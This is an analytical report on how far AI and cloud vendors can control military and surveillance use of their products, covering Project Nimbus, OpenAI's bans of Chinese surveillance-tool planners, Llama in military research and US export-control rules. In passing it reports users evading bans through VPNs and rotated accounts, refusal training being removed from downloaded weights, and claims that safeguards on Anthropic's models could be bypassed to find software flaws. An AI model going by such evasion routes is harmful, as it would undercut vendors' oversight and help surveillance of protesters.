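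In a newer complaint about a smaller component, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the corporate watchdog Eko asked the Dutch regulator on 7 December 2026 to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, pray or get medical care. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that whistleblower records link the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions to Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. The evidence about the archive also came from insiders. Thousands of harmless apps need the same functions as Al Munasseq. On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its remaining contracts may contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

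### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could suspend the unit's access because the ministry was an ordinary commercial customer under its standard terms. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that power in 2021, when they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government for an initial seven years. Both the defence ministry and the military are customers. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) found that the arrangement also covers Israeli arms makers.

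The three outlets that exposed the archive also produced the main account of the terms. The Wire's republished version of their investigation, *No restrictions and a secret wink*, describes leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised contract. According to these documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access or restrict its use, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the "any lawful use" term the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, with the customer's own law as the limit.

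Israeli officials drafted these terms in anticipation of a case like Microsoft's, fearing that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push a supplier to withdraw. They also worried that a foreign court might order a company to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell Israel. According to the documents, the company must then send Israel a coded payment based on the dialling code of the country whose court issued the order, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that such a signal could violate the court's order.

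Google and Amazon both deny evading the law. Google called the idea "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duties of confidentiality. They were less direct about the ban on suspending service. Google declined to specify which demands it had accepted, but said it had been clear about the "terms of service and acceptable use policy" that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent or "have visibility into their workloads". Israel's finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law, but confirmed that both are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", which does little to contradict the leak.

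Google's answer could be accurate but misleading. The Intercept (2024) reported that "Adjusted Terms of Service" govern Nimbus, so the policy that applies to Israel may not be the one that Google publishes. Google also assured its staff that Nimbus was not directed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But according to an internal Google report quoted in Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies*, the company was "not permitted to restrict" what the defence ministry and security agency moved to its cloud. It could not monitor how they used the cloud either.

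If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, Amazon could find the same kinds of billing records and emails that Microsoft found, but it would have to break its contract to act on them. Foreign regulators would also have less influence, because Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel so that government data would not come under foreign rules. EFF argues that the two companies should not wait for definitive proof. It wants them to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus and to restrict services where there is a credible risk of serious harm, though the leaked terms suggest they may have already given up the right to restrict services. In April 2026, EFF reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply without giving one.

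The companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept the terms. According to Globes, Israeli defence units moved much of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google in the months before May 2026, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

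## Surveillance tools planned with ChatGPT and run on open-weight models

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 without opening any of the unit's files. OpenAI, by contrast, can read what users type into ChatGPT, and since 2025 it has published several cases of people using it to plan or repair surveillance software. But the software apparently ran on other companies' models, on computers OpenAI couldn't see.

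### Sales text and debugging for a protest monitor

The earliest of these cases comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (21 February 2025). A group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, was promoting a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the group's sales text, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. It looked for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities.

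ChatGPT wrote much of that sales text. It also proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared to run the tool. The model listed most often in the code for the analysis was llama3.1:8b, a small open-weight model from Meta. It ran through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine. In the invented pipeline, ChatGPT would have assisted the engineer in the first step, and Llama would have read and summarised the messages.

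OpenAI inferred the group's location from prompts in Chinese and activity during Chinese business hours. It learned the tool's purpose largely from the users' descriptions. The code alone would have been much harder to interpret, since marketing firms also need software that downloads posts and has a language model summarise them. But sales text is weak evidence of what a product has done, because sellers exaggerate. OpenAI could not verify that any embassy had received a report.

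The company banned the accounts under its rules against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals. It did not learn whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. It suggested that operators of open-source models could help assess the impact. That could work if a hosting company had been running Llama for the group. If the group ran it on its own computers, the group was the only operator, and Meta had no logs to check.

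### Plans for a "probe" and a travel warning system

In October 2025 OpenAI described users who wanted documents rather than working software. One, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people in an undefined high-risk category were travelling.

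The second proposal closely resembles the interior ministry's watch list, but ChatGPT contributed little. The user did not ask it to build the system, and OpenAI could not tell what technology the user had in mind. OpenAI also could not confirm that a Chinese government body had ever used either tool. It banned both users. According to KRDO, Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CNN that Chinese surveillance existed before these tools and that officials now hope AI will make them a little better at it.

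A well-written proposal can still matter, since it may win the budget for a system that engineers then build elsewhere. It is also unusually easy to recognise as a breach because it has to explain what the system is for, which working code need not do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that much of the activity OpenAI investigates falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or modify code could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI is therefore more likely to catch the person who writes the proposal than a careful programmer who contributes far more to the tool.

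OpenAI cautions that its cases appear to show individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it, so they offer only a limited view of how Chinese agencies use AI. The cases also include only accounts that OpenAI chose to ban and write about, so they are a poor guide to how often it misses such work.

### A refused plan and a partial answer in 2026

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives better evidence of what happens after a model refuses, though it concerns a propaganda campaign rather than a monitoring tool. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead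 without ChatGPT.

OpenAI could confirm some of the user's claims about propaganda, because propaganda has to appear in public. It found a hashtag from the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that almost nobody had read. OpenAI had no way to confirm that the "probe" existed, largely because a monitoring tool can collect posts without publishing anything.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and AI models running locally for monitoring, profiling and translation. One report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, a vision system that detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, although the earlier Qianyue code makes it more believable. If the reports are accurate, the operation used ChatGPT mainly to edit its paperwork and ran its monitoring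 on models that no American vendor controlled.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes the newest monitoring case. Users who were also producing political cartoons asked ChatGPT for a concept for a tool to monitor online opinion. The tool would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. OpenAI connected the users to China's public security system because their prompts used its vocabulary, for instance in requests for risk assessments of protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI could not identify the institution they worked for.

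This time the model partly complied, writing about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offering no ideas on how to collect it. OpenAI presents this as a limit on what the users obtained, and the advice may well have been no better than a textbook's. But storing data for surveillance can also cause harm, as Unit 8200's archive on Azure showed.

### What a ban takes away

When OpenAI closes an account, the user loses ChatGPT's help with editing, translation and programming but keeps the code it has already repaired and the proposal it has already written. The model inside the tool is unaffected, because Llama's parameters are a file on the user's disk and Ollama can run them without an internet connection. A ban would stop a tool that sent every post to OpenAI for analysis, but the Qianyue code apparently did not do this.

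According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a consultant to Mali's security authorities built a system with Claude's help that gathers data from mobile phone companies there. If the system does not call Claude while it runs, it can keep collecting data after Anthropic has closed the consultant's account.

Users can also come back. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the accounts in the June case reached them through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Anthropic found a fake-news operator in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. It found another operation, in Kenya, through a tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement. Sharing such tips makes it harder to move between American vendors but does not affect someone who switches to a downloaded model.

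Bans still have some value because they impose delay, and a group that needed ChatGPT to debug its code may struggle to fix the next fault. The investigation behind a ban can also help companies that control other parts of the pipeline. OpenAI's February 2025 report describes an unrelated case in which suspected North Korean users were debugging code that contained web addresses for previously unknown malicious programs. OpenAI submitted the addresses to a scanning service, and several security companies now detect the programs.

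Social networks are the companies best placed to act against a tool like Qianyue, since it needs a constant supply of their posts. Meta could not see the tool as the publisher of Llama, but it could look for the accounts that were collecting posts from Facebook and Instagram, which it also owns.

A ban also has a drawback for the vendor, which stops learning about the operation. OpenAI learned about the local use of DeepSeek and Qwen only because an official kept asking ChatGPT to edit status reports. But continuing to serve such a user to get information would be hard to defend, because the editing itself helps a campaign of harassment.

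### Llama in Chinese military research

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which left Meta with no user account to ban. Six researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body, had described the work in a paper that June. They took an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions. They hoped later versions would help with strategic planning, simulation training and command.

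The paper did not show that any unit had used ChatBIT. It reported that ChatBIT performed better than some other models but did not explain how performance was measured, and 100,000 records is a small amount of data for training a language model. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare, and another on using Llama to process data for the police. Together, the papers show that Chinese military and police researchers were experimenting with Llama, but not that anyone had deployed a system built on it.

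Meta had no monitoring of its own, and the use of its model became known because the researchers published their work and journalists read it. If a military unit had adapted the same model without publishing anything, its use would probably have remained unknown. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It added that one outdated American model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

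Meta's rules for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". This ban is broader than Anthropic's clause on weapon components, since it covers an army's administrative work as well as its targeting. It would arguably cover the Qianyue tool too, if that tool did report on protesters abroad to Chinese intelligence agents. The rules are part of the licence, so if a user breaks them, Meta may end the licence and require the user to delete the model.

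Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among its partners. Its examples ranged from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to Scale AI's work on adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions.

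This exception made Meta's military rule depend on who the user is. A contractor in Virginia may adapt Llama to answer questions about an enemy's forces, while an academy in Beijing may not. The policy is coherent for a company that wants to help one side, but Meta can see no more of its allies' use than of China's. It could not tell whether a permitted user had gone from using Llama for maintenance manuals to using it to rank targets.

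### DeepSeek's abandoned military clause

The Chinese company DeepSeek's model licence of October 2023 forbade using its models "for military use in any way", with no exception for China or anyone else. The company dropped this restriction in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model for any purpose. It used the same licence for V3.1 and V3.2 later that year.

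Anyone who holds a copy of R1 can keep using it without a military clause, whatever terms DeepSeek attaches to newer models. The provincial police teams that reportedly tried DeepSeek-R1 would therefore not have broken its licence, and neither would an arms maker. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned weapons company, had unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology. This would have clearly breached the 2023 licence, but it is permitted if the model was released under the MIT licence.

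### Enforcing a licence on public weights

A licence can have legal force even when the material is free. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. A vendor could try the same argument against a military user, but it would first have to show that copyright protects a model's parameters. That is unsettled because an automatic training process produces them, rather than a person.

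The practical obstacles are larger, because the vendor has to discover the use, prove which model the system contains, and find a court whose orders the user will obey. The Chinese military, for example, is unlikely to obey a California court order to delete ChatBIT. No vendor is publicly known to have sued anyone for using downloaded weights in breach of a military-use clause.

Meta has had little success in controlling copies of its models. When the first Llama leaked beyond approved researchers in March 2023, Meta had the code-sharing site GitHub remove a script for downloading it, but people kept exchanging the weights through file-sharing networks. Meta's later licences allow redistribution, and anyone can download llama3.1:8b from Ollama with a one-line command and no identity check. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training, but a user with modest equipment can train that away,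 and the copy lacks the vendor's classifiers and monitoring that protect a hosted model.

A licence mainly restrains organisations that have something to lose by breaching it. A US defence contractor has lawyers, auditors and government customers who would object to unlicensed software in a targeting system, so such firms had reason to want the permission Meta's exception gave them. Cloud companies that host Llama can also close a customer's account over a breach. The military clause therefore restrained American and allied contractors, whom Meta later exempted, far more than it restrained the Chinese researchers whose work Meta condemned.

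A vendor that wants to keep a model out of surveillance systems has its best opportunity before release, when it can still offer access only through its own servers. Once it releases the weights, it has leverage only over future models. A chip maker whose parts reach an army through resellers can at least refuse the next order, but someone who has downloaded Llama can keep using it without going back to Meta.

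## The US military end-use rule

Publishing a model for everyone generally takes it outside US export control. But a company that sells chips, machines or software to particular foreign buyers may need a licence, depending on who the buyers are and what they will do with the product. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, specify when a licence is needed. Under the April 2026 version of the bureau's *General Prohibitions*, anyone may export without a licence unless the regulations require one. Section 744.21, on military end uses and users, and section 744.22, on military intelligence, create licence requirements for many otherwise unrestricted items.

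### Which exports need a licence

The official text of section 744.21, the bureau's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, dates from 18 December 2024. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, an online copy of the regulations, still included the section in July 2026. For Russia and Belarus, the section covers every item "subject to the EAR", which means goods, software and technology in the United States, American products wherever they are, and some foreign products that depend on American parts or technology. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items listed in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*. CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of that list includes both bulk depleted uranium and fairly ordinary electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment.

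An exporter needs a licence if, when it exports such an item, it has "knowledge" that the buyer intends the item "entirely or in part" for a military end use in one of the seven countries, or for one of their military end users. The same applies to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country. A distributor in Singapore that resells listed American equipment to a Chinese naval shipyard therefore has the same duty as the manufacturer.

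Military end users include the armed forces, the national guard, the national police and most government intelligence agencies. They also include any person or company whose "actions or functions" are intended to support military end uses. If the buyer is a military end user, the purpose of the purchase does not matter, so a listed computer for the Chinese navy needs a licence even if it is for payroll. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. For Russia and Belarus, its policy is to deny them, except those for food and medicine, which it considers case by case.

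BIS also relies on military end-use and end-user controls when it loosens other controls. In August 2026 the Commerce Department raised the endurance threshold for national security controls on certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept the military end-use and end-user controls on the less capable drones and their software.

The rule's main limit is that it covers only certain countries. Israel is not one of them, so section 744.21 would not have applied to Microsoft's storage for Unit 8200. The rule also does not apply to sales to the Pentagon. Iran and North Korea are not on the list because wider embargoes already restrict exports to them.

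### Incorporation and contribution

One way an item can have a military end use is by being incorporated into a military item, as when a chip is soldered into a missile. Military items are those described on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms, or in certain military entries on the Commerce Control List, such as those for some armoured vehicles.

The definition also covers any item that "supports or contributes to" developing, producing, installing, operating, maintaining, repairing or renovating a military item. The supporting item does not have to become part of the weapon. A machine tool that cuts missile casings contributes to production, a diagnostic laptop in a tank workshop contributes to repair, and software used to design a drone's wing contributes to development.

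This second part of the definition matters most for distant contributions. If incorporation were the only test, a supplier could defend itself by showing that its product was used only in the office. Much of a general model's work for a weapons maker is writing or checking that is finished before the weapon exists.

The text sets no minimum contribution, so on a literal reading, a lamp in a missile factory contributes to production. For China, the special list excludes most such trivial items, but for Russia they would be excluded only if the exporter did not know about the military use. That breadth is easier to accept for a country whose military the United States wants to cut off almost completely than for an ordinary trading partner.

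The definition still requires a contribution to a military *item*, so it is harder to apply to software that produces information. A summary of intercepted messages may help a general plan a campaign without helping anyone operate or repair a particular weapon. The Munitions List partly fills this gap because it includes some intelligence software. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), the department rewrote the relevant entry in 2014, then realised that exporters might think it no longer covered "intelligence-analytics software". It temporarily restored the old wording in 2015 and has kept renewing it, most recently until 30 August 2028.

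The entry covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that can "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes radio signals. A general model was not specially designed for intelligence, so it does not fit. But an integrator's product for interpreting radio intercepts might fit. If it does, any code the integrator builds into it has a military end use by incorporation.

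### The wider rule for military intelligence

BIS introduced separate military-intelligence controls in January 2021 with its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The current section 744.22, the bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (25 February 2025), covers everything subject to the EAR, with no special list of items for any country. Exporters need a licence if they know an item is for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or a country that the United States embargoes or classes as supporting terrorism. Licence applications again face a presumption of denial.

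A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. BIS's examples include Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian intelligence agencies remain under section 744.21.

The definition of a military-intelligence end use is narrower than its counterpart in section 744.21. It covers developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing military items, or incorporating items into them, in support of a military-intelligence organisation, but it omits the phrase "supports or contributes to". The omission rarely matters when the organisation is the customer, because even word-processing software then needs a licence.

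Section 744.6 also requires Americans to get permission before personally helping such organisations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) overview of these controls. According to the BIS notice *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), limits of this type can apply even if the help involves no item subject to the EAR. An American who repaired a foreign-made radio receiver for the GRU could therefore need a licence. But BIS says it has never applied the limits to activities relating to published software, so it is doubtful whether they cover an American who adapts a freely downloadable model for the GRU.

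### Knowledge and red flags

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes positive knowledge that a fact exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes in its general provisions that the term includes "reason to know". BIS may infer awareness of a high probability if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. An exporter who suspects that a customer is an army front and decides not to ask can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

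BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to Part 732 of the regulations, lists warning signs called red flags. Several concern the buyer:

- The customer is reluctant to say what the product is for.
- The product does not fit the customer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers.
- The customer does not know how the product performs but wants it anyway.
- The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
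- The customer offers cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance.

Others concern the shipment, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination, an abnormal route, or packaging that does not suit the stated destination.

If there are no red flags, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says without investigating further. If there are red flags, it has to inquire, and it may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from volunteering awkward information. An exporter that cannot resolve the concern should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

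This guidance suits physical goods better than software, because a customer who downloads a program or sends prompts gives the supplier no odd packaging or shipping route to notice. Red flags about the customer's business still apply, and the data can provide others. For example, it is a red flag if a self-described logistics firm asks for software to process gun-camera footage. But nothing about the engineer's ordinary loading code would seem suspicious, so an exporter who wrote it for a convincing front company would probably lack knowledge.

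### Cadence and the Chinese military university

In a July 2025 case, BIS applied the phrase "reason to know" to Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that its customer "Central South CAD Center" was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. The university was on the Entity List, BIS's main list of foreign organisations that need special licences.

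BIS said Cadence had been aware of circumstances that "should have prompted further diligence". The company's lawyers eventually identified the red flags and worked to end the relationship with the customer, but Cadence then exported to another entity connected with that customer. BIS treated those exports as a further violation because Cadence already knew of the problem. Cadence admitted 61 violations of the EAR, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports in a parallel criminal case, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

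The case was based on the Entity List rather than the military end-use rule, so BIS had to show only who the customer was, not that any chip went into a weapon. When a supplier sells general-purpose design tools, the customer's identity is much easier to prove than the end use, and it is also easier for the supplier to find out.

A company can also know who the end users are without realising that it needs a licence. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software made in Germany with equipment derived from US technology. Bosch knew, as Miller & Chevalier recounts, that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users, but it missed that a 2020 rule required US licences for those products. BIS blamed a small compliance team without enough expertise or resources.

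### Letters, lists, statements and checks

The government often knows more about a foreign buyer than the exporter does. Under both sections, BIS can send a company an is-informed letter if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. The letter can require a licence for any item, even one outside the special list for China, and once the company is notified, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the risk. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. BIS must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days.

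Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to US exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued public restrictions. The letters are quick and precise, but they are also secret, so a competitor that received none may keep selling to the same customer. In June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic a letter that cited section 744.22 but did not specify which military-intelligence uses were at issue, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

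BIS keeps the Military End-User List as a public warning to exporters. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*, a copy from August 2026, requires a licence for every item on the special list when a listed organisation is a party to the transaction. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove one. The list is not exhaustive, so an exporter must still work out whether an unlisted customer inside the covered countries is a military end user.

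Companies can use subsidiaries to get around a list. In September 2025, BIS extended its list-based controls to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It suspended the change six weeks later during trade negotiations with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary may not be covered by its parent's listing, although it can still be a military end user in its own right.

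Exporters can also ask the buyer for a written promise. Before applying for a licence to export items with nuclear end uses, the exporter must get a signed statement from the end user that it will not use them for forbidden nuclear activities, according to CustomsMobile. Section 744.21 has no equivalent form, but an application under it must include everything the exporter knows about the military end use and end user. A signed statement gives an honest buyer a reason to check its plans and gives prosecutors evidence if the buyer lied, but it does not prove what happened to the goods.

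BIS sends officials on end-use checks, either before a shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine or afterwards to see whether the item is where it should be. If BIS cannot establish that a buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which restricts further exports. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS called these checks a critical element of its work. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for 2026 and that it began hiring more agents and overseas officers.

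An official can check a machine tool by finding it on the factory floor and reading its serial number. Code is much harder to check, since a buyer can show the official one harmless installation and run a copy somewhere else. A summary leaves even less to inspect, because its effect is on the decisions of the analyst who read it.

### The six steps as exports

Suppose each of the model's contributions to the invented pipeline is an export of software or technology from the United States, leaving aside whether a model's answer legally counts as one. If the recipient is the Russian army, the exporter needs a licence for all five contributions, even the summary. The fifth step, the officer's approval, involves no export because it is a human decision.

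If the recipient is the Chinese army, whether section 744.21 requires a licence depends on whether the item is on the special list. Code and text written for one customer usually have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, so they are classed as EAR99, and no EAR99 item is on the special list. Section 744.21 might therefore not cover even the ranked list of vehicles, though the State Department's separate rules on arms and defence services might. Section 744.22 would require a licence to send the same file to the Joint Staff's Intelligence Bureau, whatever the file contained, and the licence would almost certainly be refused.

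The system's purpose matters more when the exporter deals with the integrator, a private company that may also work for banks. The table is based on the assumption that the exporter knows this purpose.

| Contribution | Military end use? |
|---|---|
| 1. Loading code | Yes, if it becomes part of software that is itself a military item; otherwise only if it contributes to one |
| 2. Summary of messages | Doubtful, unless it feeds the targeting software |
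| 3. Database entries | Probably, because the targeting software uses them |
| 4. Ranked list | Probably, because it contributes to operating the weapon that strikes |
| 5. Officer's approval | No export |
| 6. Machine-readable order | Yes, because the weapon's control software acts on it |

The ranked list is only probably covered because an integrator could argue that choosing a target is a decision about a weapon, not part of operating it. The official examples in a separate rule on general-purpose microprocessors weaken that argument. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744*, they include chips in targeting radar and in command and control systems, which help people decide where to aim.

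If the integrator's work does support a military end use, the integrator may itself become a military end user. The exporter would then need a licence to send it any covered item, including a tool for the bank project. If the exporter knows about the military work, this makes it harder for the integrator to get military components by ordering them one harmless piece at a time.

The rule also depends on what each party knows or has reason to suspect at the time of the transfer. An exporter that sold the loading code for a bank two years ago, with no reason to suspect any other use, did not need a military end-use licence. A person who later passes the code to the army needs one if the code is a covered item and that person knows where it is going. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't specify which date counts or who is responsible.

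In the interior ministry's version, a face-matching system for demonstrations is not a military item, so most of the contributions have no military end use. But the national police are military end users under the rule. Every contribution would need a licence if it were going to the Russian police, but only items on the special list would need one if they were going to the Chinese police. A ministry in a country outside the rule could buy the whole system without a licence under either section, regardless of how it treated the protesters.

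### The 2024 proposals

On 29 July 2024 BIS proposed closing several of these gaps. The military end-use rule would have covered all items subject to the EAR for every covered country, so the ranked list for the Chinese army would have needed a licence. The list of covered countries would have expanded to include all those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS also proposed adding mercenaries and paramilitary forces to the definition of a military end user.

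Companies that merely support military end uses would have become a separate category, "military-support end users", and exports to them would have needed a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List. For an integrator in Russia, this would have been looser than the present rule. But the same integrator might have fallen into another new category, "intelligence end users", which would have included civilian agencies and private companies that perform intelligence functions for them in 45 countries, not including Israel. BIS counted processing, analysing and disseminating information among those functions, and much of the general model's work in the pipeline is of this kind.

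The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to restrict what Americans do for these customers, as well as what they ship. One of its examples was "information technology services to support ordinary business activities" of an intelligence agency. The proposal would have covered work as indirect as keeping the agency's office network running, although BIS planned to exempt purely administrative services.

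A companion proposal on surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have created controls on "foreign-security end users", meaning police and security services, and on Americans who support them. It would also have put facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning on the Commerce Control List, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). In the ministry's pipeline, the vision system that matches faces from a demonstration fits that description, but only the end-user controls could have covered the general model that ranks the matches.

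In *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed*, the law firm Akin Gump expected the wider rules to require "dramatic expansions" of exporters' compliance programmes, with more training, certificates from buyers, and screening of suppliers and customers. A company selling a general tool to thousands of foreign customers would have had to find out which of them did intelligence work for a government.

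BIS has adopted neither proposal. Its 2025 agenda scheduled a proposed rule on military and intelligence end users for August 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the rule as pending in September. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* reports that it was on the agenda again in July 2026, as a proposed rule due within a year. This suggests that BIS may start again with a new draft.

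The plan for foreign security services does not appear in the same summary of the July 2026 agenda, which also includes no rule on facial recognition. In 2025 BIS withdrew a proposal to change which items it controls for crime-control reasons, which may have been the facial recognition part of the plan. BIS did amend this area of the regulations in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but that rule concerns advanced chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power.

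## Whether remote access counts as an export

A vendor that sells access to a general model keeps the model on a server and returns only answers, whereas an exporter ships a chip or sends a file. Until June 2026, US officials generally treated such remote use as a service outside export control. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. Five months later, the department used a different legal route to control the rental of advanced chips.

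### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control order shortly after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an is-informed letter, so it applied only to Anthropic. The company now needed a licence to give foreign persons access to either model, whatever country they were in, and this included its own foreign employees in the United States. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

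The reported concern was hacking. A US company, which Axios identifies as Amazon, had warned the government that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Users might then get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. According to Just Security, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and common to other models.

Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22. He did not name a military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing such a use, but knows of no precedent for applying section 744.22 to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

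In effect, Lutnick used a rule about purpose to restrict access by nationality. On paper, a Danish hospital needed a licence to sort its appointments with Fable 5, while an American arms maker with only American staff did not. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to find out whether each user was a US citizen or lawful resident, which an email address or payment card does not show. If an integrator had built Claude into its own product, Anthropic would have needed the same information about the integrator's users.

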